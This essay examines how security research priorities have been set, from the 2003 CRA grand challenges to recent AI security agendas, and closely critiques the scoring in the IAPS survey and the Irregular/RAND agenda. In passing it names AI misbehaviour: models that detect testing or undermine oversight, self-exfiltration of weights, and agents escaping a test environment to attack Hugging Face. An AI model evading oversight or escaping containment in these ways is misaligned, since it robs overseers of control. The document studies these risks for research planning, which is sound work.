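The CRA's steering committee did not want what it called an arbitrary "top 10" list. It wanted a few grand challenges, ambitious goals that would inspire the best researchers and that the research community would think worth paying for. The group excluded any problem that people already knew how to approach. It also thought that each challenge should set a deadline, explain why existing methods were inadequate, and define success clearly enough for anyone to tell whether researchers had achieved it. The participants settled on four:

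1. Eradicate widespread viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks within ten years.
2. Develop the science and tools to build trustworthy large-scale systems for purposes such as critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.
3. Give users of future computer systems security and privacy that they can understand and manage.
4. Within ten years, make tools for managing the risks of information systems as good as those for managing financial risk.

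Only the first and fourth goals have deadlines. It would be hard to tell whether the second and third, as published, had been achieved. An earlier, much more precise version of the second called for a system that would count the votes in a national election with 100% accuracy by November 2008. But a US national election consists of thousands of separate contests under different state and local rules, and a counting system would not have met other requirements, such as keeping ballots secret. The goal was easy to test but showed a poor understanding of elections, so the group needed someone who ran elections as much as it needed another computer scientist.

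In 2023 DeMillo and Spafford invited the original participants to spend six weeks reviewing the results online. Many said that none of the challenges had been met. The journal version of *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* reports hardly any progress on measuring risk in twenty years. Some participants thought that a shop, an army and a social media user meant such different things by "risk" that they might never share a unit for measuring it. There had been progress on security for ordinary users, but devices and their connections had multiplied so much that the goal seemed further away than in 2003.

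The participants had also badly misjudged the first challenge, treating viruses and spam as a problem that researchers could solve once, when attackers kept developing new methods. Their cost estimates were far too low to pay for eradicating malicious software. DeMillo and Spafford report one estimate of $400–600 million over ten years for all the challenges and another of $600 million over five years for the first alone, which are hard to reconcile.

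The group also barely considered ransomware and did not imagine cryptocurrency, which now makes online extortion much easier. Its members failed to agree on how cheap mobile devices would affect security, although another group with a few of the same members had predicted this more accurately in 2000. The 2003 participants had access to that group's conclusions, but most explicitly rejected them. Their discussion therefore made the final list worse on this point, because the majority discarded a correct minority view.

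Security had improved in ways that the verdict on the four challenges doesn't capture. Websites had widely adopted encryption, and better defences had made denial-of-service attacks less common. Engineers had also learned to assume that some components would be compromised, and to design systems that detect the damage, contain it and recover. In 2003 the participants had asked whether anyone could build a trustworthy system from malicious components, but had not expected such designs to become widespread. It is unclear how much of this progress happened because of the conference. The people who made the 2023 assessment had also written the challenges, although its harshness suggests that they weren't simply defending their work.

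### How far the influence can be traced

DeMillo and Spafford admit they can't say exactly how much influence the conference had, but they believe it influenced three later documents: a 2005 report by the president's advisers on information technology, the council's 2005 list, and a 2007 report from the National Academies. Conference participants helped produce all three, so the ideas had a way to spread. But the same experts might have made the same recommendations without meeting in Virginia.

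There is better evidence for one of the challenges. In his slides about the 2005 list, Maughan wrote that the council supported the CRA's goal of making information-risk management as good as financial-risk management within ten years. The council had therefore taken this target and its deadline from the conference, but measuring security was already on its first list. It had also started work on the new list in the summer of 2003, a few months before the conference.

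That still only shows that one list influenced another. Testing whether the conference changed research would require comparing what happened to the four challenges and to similar proposals that narrowly missed the final list. If funding for the four grew faster from the same starting point, the conference probably helped. Without that comparison, growth in funding could reflect the rising number of attacks.

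DeMillo and Spafford also point out that more than half of the leading participants later became research leaders in cybersecurity. But the committee had chosen them from 220 applicants, presumably because they were already promising. Their later success therefore doesn't show that the meeting helped them, though a meeting may well help such people by introducing them to each other and teaching them to defend their priorities.

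The council claimed that its first list had influenced the research strategies of several organisations. Its members were well placed to know, because they controlled much of the money, but they were also assessing their own work. The 2005 document does not name any project that an agency funded because of the list.

### The case against ranking

In *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council warned that threats change so quickly that setting priorities too strictly could leave the country unprepared. It urged policymakers not to neglect potentially important topics for the sake of a shorter list. The committee described 26 research topics, including speculative ones such as defences inspired by biology, and presented them as examples of useful work rather than as priorities.

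The rejected forecast about mobile devices illustrates this danger. Neglect is also slow to reverse, because a field needs people as well as money. Suppose a funder drops a topic and its researchers move to other work. If attackers turn to that topic five years later, the funder can restore the grants within months, but training new specialists takes years.

Despite the committee's argument, funders still have to choose. A funder who can afford ten projects cannot support 26 topics properly. If experts refuse to rank them, the choice falls to an official who may know less, or depends on who happens to apply. Other experts can at least criticise a published ranking, which can also help agencies coordinate. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security expected each agency to pick whatever suited it from an unranked list. Under that approach, a problem that every agency regards as another's job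 may get no money.

The committee did do some ranking. It organised much of its report around four areas, chosen because it judged that progress in them would bring enormous benefits: limiting the damage from attacks, holding people accountable for what they do on a system, getting organisations to adopt better security, and deterring or punishing attackers. It declined to rank the topics within each area. Selecting only broad areas makes a serious mistake less likely, but it gives a funder much less help, since few people would argue against any of the four.

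A related worry is that choosing a few problems too early stifles debate about the rest. In the journal version of *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*, DeMillo and Spafford say that the 2003 conference led to more vigorous discussion instead. They organised the conference, so they have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the council's next list, two years later, gives it some support. It included insider attacks and the origin of information, neither of which was among the four grand challenges.

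On balance, it seems better to rank problems but reserve some money for work outside the ranking. A funder could spend four-fifths of its budget on the problems that experts rank highest and the rest on good proposals about anything else. The split is a guess, but the remaining fifth would pay for a few people to keep working on topics that most experts currently dismiss. The funder should also record minority opinions so it can return to them if circumstances change.

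### Meetings on AI security

The organisers of recent AI meetings have tried to produce something more detailed than the single AI entry in the Academies' list. In June 2025, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves published the results of a workshop on agents as *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*. Their employers had organised the workshop: RAND, the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences. Early feedback from people at an AI security forum in Paris helped shape it.

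The organisers divided the discussion into three tracks: the design of agents, how to measure and evaluate them, and future attack methods. They gave each track a list of questions, and one question kept coming up: what technical limitations prevent progress on this topic? This helps find open problems because, to answer it, experts have to explain why present methods don't stop a threat such as agents leaking private data. If asked only about their concerns, they may just name the threat, which everyone already knows about.

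The finished report has three parts: protecting agents from outsiders, protecting the data and goals that users entrust to them, and protecting other systems from malicious agents. The first two closely follow the topics of the workshop sessions, so the organisers had settled part of the structure before the workshop began. This probably made the discussion more productive but also made it harder for participants to raise problems that didn't fit.

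Within each part, Nichols and colleagues set security goals and suggest work towards them. They label each suggestion as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need, a communication need or a combination of these, though they call the labels approximate. For example, finding out how well an agent can evade detection is a research need, and writing a standard inventory of an agent's components is an engineering need. Working out how specialists should attack agents to test them is both an open problem and a research need. A university funder could use the labels to avoid paying for routine engineering, and a company could use them to find work that its staff could start now.

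The participants repeatedly asked for a shared test environment that realistically imitates the networks and services where people will use agents. Researchers now test defences in different environments and can't easily compare the results. The request seems well founded, because adversarial machine learning progressed faster once researchers could measure attacks on image classifiers in the same way. A realistic environment would also need strong containment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 started out in a test environment.

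Nichols and colleagues state that the workshop did not prioritize its suggestions, and that the report had no formal peer review and may not reflect every contributor's views. They propose questions for later meetings, including which tasks are critical for security but unlikely to become commercial products. An answer would especially help public and philanthropic funders, because companies are likely to neglect those tasks.

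The National Academies held a meeting on 20 and 21 April 2026 to identify research priorities and inform future research programmes, though its results would take months to publish. D'Amico reports that speakers from organisations including Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm discussed infrastructure, threats, ways to measure AI security, and agents. According to the agenda, Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois spoke in the opening session on why researchers need to shorten their research cycles.

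The National Academies' issue paper is to use the discussion as one of its sources. It is meant to explain where conventional computer security falls short for AI, describe new threats and defences, and identify promising research. On 20 August, four months after the meeting, the Academies still listed the paper as in progress, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. Until it is published, nobody outside the project can tell which of the speakers' proposals were kept or why.

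The Singapore Consensus covers AI safety more broadly, including security. Singapore's government organised the first meeting in April 2025 and the second in May 2026, when more than 100 people from 13 countries took part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a different order of work from the CRA's. It began as a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other recent agendas. The draft went to a steering committee and all the participants, and was revised several times in response to written comments and discussions in person.

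Starting with a draft saves time and lets many more people contribute than could write a document together. But participants who receive a finished structure tend to comment on it instead of proposing something completely different. The Singapore Consensus also looked for points of broad agreement, so a proposal that only a few experts supported was unlikely to be included, even if those experts were right. The Consensus and the International AI Safety Report are not two independent opinions, because the Consensus draws on the report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus.

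The 2025 Consensus had three areas of research: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and attacks that nobody prevents. Casper and Mindermann explain that it became a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

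They also identified research that had become more pressing over the year:

- *Misuse.* Criminals increasingly used AI for cyberattacks and to make sexual images of people without their consent. The writers want research on preventing such misuse and on limiting the harm it does.
- *Open-weight models.* Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards. By common benchmarks, they were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.
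- *Models that undermine oversight.* Some models can tell when they are being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check the supervision.

The third change is a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs, making its actions traceable, and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Developers can apply some of the principles fairly easily with existing tools, but the security of systems with many agents remains a research problem.

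The editions are one year apart, whereas sixteen years separate the 2009 roadmap from the Academies' 2025 list. Frequent revision lets the writers respond to new attacks, but it could also encourage them to follow the news. If priorities change every year, a doctoral student's topic may drop off the list before the thesis is finished. The 2026 edition avoids much of this problem by keeping the original three areas and updating their contents.

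Casper and Mindermann note that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. The council made a similar complaint in 2005, that good results from research laboratories often failed to reach the systems people used. A better list of research problems won't help much in such cases, because developers need a reason to adopt the solutions they already have. The Academies were therefore right to include suppliers' incentives in their 2025 list.

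The Singapore Consensus lists urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to child safety, but doesn't rank them. A funder who can afford only one area gets no more help in choosing than the workshop on agents offers. By contrast, the experts behind the Irregular and RAND agenda ranked areas of work by importance. More than 20 experts informed that agenda, according to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*.

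## Scoring and ranking research problems

A group of experts can rank research problems without agreeing on an order. Each expert rates each problem on a numerical scale, and the organisers combine the ratings with a formula. If the organisers publish enough of the numbers, outsiders can check how the ranking was produced and how easily it might have been different. Two agendas that cover AI security, one from May 2025 and one from July 2026, used this method, and both include enough of the numbers for a partial check.

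### A survey of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran a survey to find out which technical research would reduce the risks of AI most for each extra dollar. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided the field into 20 categories and 105 smaller areas. They based the list largely on an earlier review of problems with language models and revised it after talking to about 15 specialists. The list covers much more than AI security, including fairness, ethics and the theory of deep learning, but leaves out policy and governance.

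They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. The invitations went mainly to people who had written the papers cited as examples of work in each area. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise. For each area in a category, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- *Importance.* Solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
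- *Tractability.* An extra targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances on the area's underlying problems.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each area and multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability.

The highest possible score is 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, which left 76. These are some of the results:

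| Place | Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
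| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| 65 | Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |

The respondents favored work that measures what models can do over work that defends them. Robustness to small input changes, which was the main problem in adversarial machine learning for a decade, ranked near the bottom.

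Multiplying the two averages makes sense in principle, because the benefit of a grant is the value of solving the problem times the share of the problem that the grant solves. But the ratings in this survey measure how strongly experts agree with a statement, not how large the benefit would be. An expert who strongly agrees that each of two solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm would give both a 5, even if one would prevent a thousand times as many deaths as the other.

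### First place on three ratings

Only three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its average importance would have been 4.67 and its promise 19.83, putting it third. A 3 would have put it sixth.

The sixth-ranked area, detecting abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, has much stronger support. Sixteen people rated it, and they agreed more closely than the raters of almost any other area. Reducing one of their importance ratings by a point would lower the area's promise score by 0.27 points, compared with 1.42 for the first-ranked area.

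Areas with few ratings are also more likely to rank at the very top or bottom, because a few unusually keen or harsh people can shift the average a lot. The top two areas and the bottom three had three importance ratings each. Every area with at least ten ratings on both questions ranked between sixth and 72nd. Some of the extreme scores probably reflect who happened to answer.

O'Brien and colleagues present fifteen areas as the most promising and say that each averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of them averaged less than 4 for tractability. Safety in interactions between agents, in eleventh place, averaged 3.86, and research on how language models reason, in twelfth place, averaged 3.50. Two other areas met the rule but aren't among the fifteen, one on transparency and communication protocols and one on aligning AI with the values of different groups. The published fifteen are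 the areas with the highest promise scores. The mistake does little damage because the full results are in an appendix, so readers can apply the rule correctly themselves.

A harder problem to fix is that different people rated different areas. Every area in the category on interactions between agents finished in the top 30, which O'Brien and colleagues interpret as growing concern about such systems. But the same thing would happen if the few people who chose that category were unusually enthusiastic about it. Similarly, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which *Expert Survey*, IAPS's web summary, takes as a sign of broad optimism. But people tend to think well of the field they chose to work in, so most would be expected to find one. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous.

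They ask readers to treat the results as showing a general direction and as one piece of evidence among many. They note that respondents suggested 16 further research directions, so the list of areas was incomplete.

### Important problems that cost too much

Several areas of security scored well on importance and badly on tractability:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
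| Access control and hardening of interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Integrity of the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Security of weights and cryptographic keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |

Only two of the 76 areas scored higher on importance than access control, but it ranked 44th overall because its four raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years.

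The wording of the question probably explains part of this. Suppose an expert is sure that $200 million would produce hardware able to keep weights secret from a state, but that $10 million would pay for little more than a design. She has to disagree with the statement about tractability, as does a colleague who thinks the problem can't be solved. Their low ratings look the same, but only she would advise a rich government to fund the work.

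O'Brien and colleagues separately list the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability. They suggest that funders spend less than $10 million within the first two years on tests of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and multi-agent test environments. For hardware and infrastructure security, they recommend coordinated programmes that cost more than $10 million and run from the second year to the fifth.

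Two research areas can get the same promise score for different reasons. Access control and building AI systems whose behaviour engineers can verify both scored 13.06. Raters thought access control was very important but hard to advance cheaply. The ratings for verifiable systems had middling averages, 3.92 and 3.33, because the raters disagreed more than those for any other area. A funder with plenty of money might back access control, while someone considering verifiable systems should first find out what the raters disagreed about.

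### The Irregular and RAND scores

Gekker and colleagues used a longer procedure for the Irregular and RAND agenda. They invited 30 people to scoping interviews, spoke to five, and drew up a first list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then proposed more at a workshop. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 68 projects. Participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5 without conferring, then discussed their reasons.

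Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take, counting money, organisational difficulty and the need for coordination. Two researchers also searched public sources for work on each project from roughly the past five years, leaving out student projects and anything else too small to make a real difference. Because different people rated importance and effort, an enthusiast couldn't improve a favourite project's ratings on both. In the IAPS survey, the same person answered both questions.

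Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues replaced them with numbers much further apart:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value used | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

They did this to match the descriptions in the experts' scoring guide. The stretched scale makes sense if a few projects are far more valuable than the rest, because a funder should then prefer a project that some experts think is among those few. Suppose four of ten experts give a project a 5 and the other six give it a 2, while all ten give a second project a 3. On the ordinary scale, the first project averages 3.2 and the second 3.0. On the stretched scale, they average about 40 and 1. But this works only if the experts meant a 5 to be worth ten 4s, and they were rating dozens of projects at a single workshop, so they may not have chosen their scores that carefully.

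The final step combines all three kinds of data:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+1" stands for the new project. If k teams already work on a problem, the formula gives a new team 1/(k + 1) of the value of solving it. A project with importance 40 and effort 5 scores 8 if nobody is working on it, 4 if one team is, and 0.8 if nine teams are.

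This makes the score very sensitive to mistakes when the count is small. When the researchers found no existing work but a company was secretly working on the problem, the score was twice as high as it should have been. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed confidential work in companies and governments, but add that the number of existing efforts affected the results less than importance or effort did. Another weakness is that the score assumes all teams contribute equally, when the tenth team to work on a hard problem may be the one that solves it.

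### The effect of dividing

Gekker and colleagues publish the importance and cost-effectiveness of 20 of the 68 projects, but not the number they divided by. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness recovers it approximately. For a hub that collects tools and guidance on AI security, importance is 8.75 and cost-effectiveness is 2.29, and 8.75 ÷ 2.29 is about 3.8. The last column of this table is the result of the same arithmetic:

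| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | about 39 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

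The figure for confidential computing is rough because the published score is rounded to 0.02, so the divisor could be from about 1,700 to 2,850.

Among the 20 published projects, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest, while the largest divisor is more than 500 times the smallest. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the divisor. Even if every expert had given confidential computing a 5, its importance score would have risen only to 100 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.05, compared with 0.51 for the project in tenth place.

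The appendix doesn't state the scale for effort, so readers can't tell how much of the 2,100 divisor for confidential computing comes from difficulty and how much from other people's work. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, the researchers must have found more than 300 existing efforts, which seems unlikely, so the effort ratings probably also went through a stretched scale. A funder needs a bigger budget if the problem is mainly difficulty, but may want to put its money elsewhere if many companies are already working on it.

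The two top-ten lists have little in common. The most cost-effective projects are mostly shared resources, specifications and playbooks. As Irregular points out, many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out.

Auditing protocols did well on both measures, with the second-highest cost-effectiveness of all. Yet they don't appear in the published table of the ten most cost-effective areas. Gekker and colleagues list them only among the most important, and they gave the free place to background checks, which had ranked eleventh. They explain this in the appendix, but a funder who reads only the summary will miss what may be the best combination of importance and price in the agenda. (Irregular itself sells audits.)

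### One vote

The importance ranking depends heavily on individual ratings. With nine raters, changing one rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points to a problem's total and so 10 points to its average. Only 11.7 points separate first place from tenth.

For some projects, we can reconstruct a set of ratings that fits the published average and spread. The figures for the deterrence strategy, which ranked first, fit nine raters who gave four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Those for confidential computing, one of the runners-up, fit eleven raters who gave four 5s and seven 4s. On this reconstruction, a third of the raters gave deterrence a 3 or lower, while nobody rated confidential computing below 4. Their ordinary averages would be 4.00 and 4.36, respectively.

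Deterrence ranked first because both projects got four 5s but fewer people rated deterrence. Participants could skip a project, and Gekker and colleagues left the missing ratings out of the average. On the stretched scale, two more ratings of 4, though favourable, would have lowered deterrence's score to 40.2, and four projects would have overtaken it.

The resource hub's ranking as the most cost-effective project in the agenda is even less secure. Its figures are consistent with twelve raters giving one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and a 1. The single 5 contributes 100 of the 105 total points. If that rater had chosen a 4, the hub's importance would have dropped from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, putting it outside the top ten.

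These calculations show that the hub's first place reflects the opinion of one person at a workshop more than the judgement of a field. The hub may still be a good idea, since it is cheap and a handful of people could start one.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that the groups were small, that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the groups, and that the stretched scale may amplify extreme ratings. They also found that the stretched scale distorted their measure of disagreement. In their example, seven experts rate a project 4 and three rate it 5, which is close agreement, but the standard deviation on the stretched scale is 43.5, larger than the average. They therefore measured disagreement on the original scale and showed it as shades of colour, with the numbers in an appendix. They didn't publish the ranking on the original scale, which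 would have let readers see how much the stretching changed the results.

### Where the two agendas agree

Both agendas support the same conclusion about three difficult problems:

| Problem | IAPS: importance and tractability, from 1 to 5 | Irregular and RAND: importance and cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4.57 and 3.43 | 42.73 and 0.02 |
| Protecting model weights | 4.50 and 3.25 | 35.54 and 0.03 |
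| Stopping a model from copying itself out | 4.00 and 2.75 | 35.20 and 0.03 |

The entries don't match exactly. For example, the Irregular and RAND project on weights is a tamper-proof hardware module, while the IAPS area also covers key management. But in both agendas the experts thought the problems important and expected progress to be expensive.

This agreement is more informative than any place in either ranking, because the two groups had different backgrounds and answered different questions. Most of the IAPS respondents who described their expertise worked in machine learning or computer science, and only one gave a government body as their main affiliation. At the Irregular and RAND workshop, four of the fourteen participants came from government, and all had experience in cybersecurity or national security. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented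 on the survey and is an author of the later agenda, but this contact between the projects seems unlikely to explain the agreement.

The top-ranked items differ for several reasons, the simplest being that the experts chose from different lists. O'Brien and colleagues excluded policy, so a deterrence strategy could not have ranked first in their survey. Gekker and colleagues concentrated on security, and their published projects include nothing close to forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow.

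The experts also rated research against different goals. The workshop participants rated how much each project would advance AI security, while the IAPS question covered severe harm from AI of any kind, including accidents and biological weapons. Someone answering the IAPS question might therefore value a test that reveals a dangerous ability more than a defence against model theft.

Finally, the formulas give different weight to how easy the work is. In the IAPS survey, tractability can multiply an area's score by at most five, so importance still has plenty of influence. In the other agenda, effort and existing work divided the scores by numbers from about 4 to more than 2,000. The IAPS formula ignores existing work. O'Brien and colleagues note that several AI companies, non-profit groups and government institutes already test models for dangerous abilities, so these tests would probably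 have ranked lower under a formula that divided by the number of teams. They argue that the area is still short of money. Ten underfunded teams may achieve less than one with enough funding, so counting teams would not settle whether an area needs more money.

### A Delphi study of risks

In both exercises, the organisers worked from a single round of ratings. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their ratings. The organisers usually repeat this until the results are stable. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can remove disagreements that came from reading a definition differently.

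Researchers at MIT and elsewhere used the method to assess the risks of AI in three rounds between September and November 2025 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The 272 experts who took part came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but each expert rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

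The experts rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each was over the following five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. For example, an expert who assigned 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points to the five levels would be predicting an average severity of 3.15 and a 15% chance of catastrophe. Unlike a single rating from 1 to 5, this method can distinguish an expert who is certain of moderate harm from one who expects either very little harm or a disaster, even if their averages are similar.

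Three risks tied for first place with an average score of 3.49: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The centralisation of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The top five were within 0.05 points of one another, even with a much larger panel and three rounds, so their order means very little.

The ranking also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when everyone on the panel chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth for severity, which only people with relevant expertise rated.

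A funder can't tell from the study which research to support. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, lists "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks" as a single risk, defined to include weaknesses in AI systems, software tools and hardware. That entry would cover nearly every problem in the narrower security agendas. Competition between developers shared first place, but a law or an agreement might do more to address it than research could.

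Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which measures would work or how tractable each risk was. They did ask them to imagine that governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 percentage points to 12%. This might mean that the risk is fairly tractable, but it might only mean that a high estimate has more room to fall. They acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations, and propose another Delphi study about the measures themselves.

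A second round of scoring would have been useful. The workshop participant who apparently gave the resource hub a 5 could have explained why, and the other eleven could have reconsidered. Perhaps that participant knew of many small companies that would use the hub, or perhaps they had understood the project differently and would have lowered their rating.

People sometimes move towards the majority because it is the majority, and the majority can be wrong, as it was about mobile devices at the 2003 conference on trustworthy computing. Saeri and colleagues had some protection against false agreement in the ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible, where they declared a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They set no such rule for severity, and the experts still disagreed widely about the chances of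 catastrophe.

Delphi studies also demand a lot of their experts. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 broad risks partly because a finer list would have overburdened their experts over three rounds. O'Brien and colleagues had 105 areas and struggled to get three ratings for some of them in a single round. A practical compromise would be to score a long list once, then run a Delphi study on the twenty or so highest-scoring problems.

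### Using the scores

Funders can still use these scores if they ignore exact ranks and look for differences too large for one or two votes to explain. In the IAPS survey, testing for deception scored 20.19 and the study of how training algorithms find good solutions scored 4.67, a gap that no single respondent could have reversed. The areas in ninth and tenth place are only 0.06 points apart, which is too little to guide a choice between them.

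The organisers could use the data they already have to remove each expert in turn, recalculate the ranking, and report how often each problem stays in the top ten. A problem that stays there every time deserves more confidence than the resource hub, which would drop out of the top ten if one vote changed. They could also publish the anonymous ratings so that others could try different formulas.

A funder can then consider its own budget. A foundation with $500,000 could reasonably start with the cheap projects in the Irregular and RAND agenda, including specifications for red teams and playbooks for incident response. A government with hundreds of millions of dollars has less reason to care about cost-effectiveness scores that penalise difficulty so heavily. It may be one of the few organisations able to pay for confidential computing that could withstand a hostile state, so that work may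 not get done if the government funds only cheap projects.

Disagreement is also useful information. The IAPS respondents differed sharply on both the importance and the tractability of data centre security. Before making a large grant, a funder could ask the people at both extremes what they expect to happen and why. They might disagree about a technical question that a small study could settle, or they might imagine the attacker differently.

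Nobody has yet shown that funding high-scoring problems yields better returns than funding low-scoring ones. The IAPS tractability ratings could be tested, because they predict whether roughly $10 million would lead to measurable advances within two years. O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents which indicators would show progress in each area. A funder that spends about that much on an area could record the indicators at the start and check them two years later. After a dozen such grants, it would begin to see whether areas with a tractability score of 4.25 make more progress than areas with a score of 2.75.

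## How government research agencies turn a problem into a programme

At DARPA, the US defence research agency, a programme manager makes the case for tackling a problem and is expected to say how they will measure success before spending any money. If the agency agrees, it invites proposals, picks several research teams, has someone else test their work, and tries to pass useful results on to the people who need them. GARD and TrojAI, two AI security programmes that started around 2020, have finished, so we can compare their results with their original goals.

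### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for judging a research project. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency uses them to assess every proposed programme. The second column of this table gives the kind of proposal each question tends to expose.

| Question | What it screens out |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in words without jargon? | Aims that turn out to be vague once the technical terms are gone |
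| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Work that repeats what already exists |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | An old method with a bigger budget |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Puzzles that matter only to the people working on them |
| What are the risks? | Plans that assume nothing will go wrong |
| How much will it cost? | Benefits too small for the price |
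| How long will it take? | Results that would arrive too late to be useful |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Projects that can't fail because nobody has defined success |

*Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, UC Davis' advice to grant writers, says that most other funding agencies now include the questions in their review criteria.

None of the eight questions is about whether a different problem deserves the money more. A programme manager with a good plan for protecting image classifiers doesn't have to show that it would improve security more than, say, work on confidential computing. The questions are therefore more useful for rejecting poor plans than for choosing between good ones, and an agency still needs some way to compare problems.

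### GARD and deceptive inputs

In February 2019 DARPA invited proposals for a programme on attacks that change a model's inputs or poison its training data. The invitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race in which defenders dealt with one attack at a time and attackers soon got round each new defence. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests to compare them.

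To explain why AI security matters, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that reads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although a real attacker could simply remove the sign.

Researchers had two weeks to send a short abstract and two months to send a full proposal. DARPA judged proposals on scientific merit, then on relevance to its mission, then on whether the costs were realistic. It did not judge them against one another. It kept the right to fund all of them or none, and did not set the size of the awards in advance. Intel, which led one team with Georgia Tech, called their part a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort.

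An organisation funded to build defences could not also build the software for testing them, and a separate government evaluator was to run the tests. This was a sensible precaution, because researchers in this field had repeatedly overestimated their own defences.

The programme was to last 48 months, starting in December 2019. The first phase covered attacks on a single camera or microphone. The second added several sensors of the same kind. The third added combinations such as sound with video, as well as defences that adapt during an attack. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world.

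DARPA based its exams on four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- N, with no attack
- P, under attack with no defence
- B, under attack with an existing defence
- M, under attack with the new defence

From these it calculated two scores:

recovery = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of images correctly, but only 10% when someone attacks it. An existing defence raises this to 34% and a new one to 70%. The new defence has recovered 60 of the 80 lost points, a score of 0.75, and it has recovered 2.5 times as much as the existing defence. DARPA set these targets:

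| Input | Phase 1: recovery, improvement | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.7, 2 | 0.95, 3 |
| Sound or video | 0.3, 1.3 | 0.7, 10 | 0.95, 100 |

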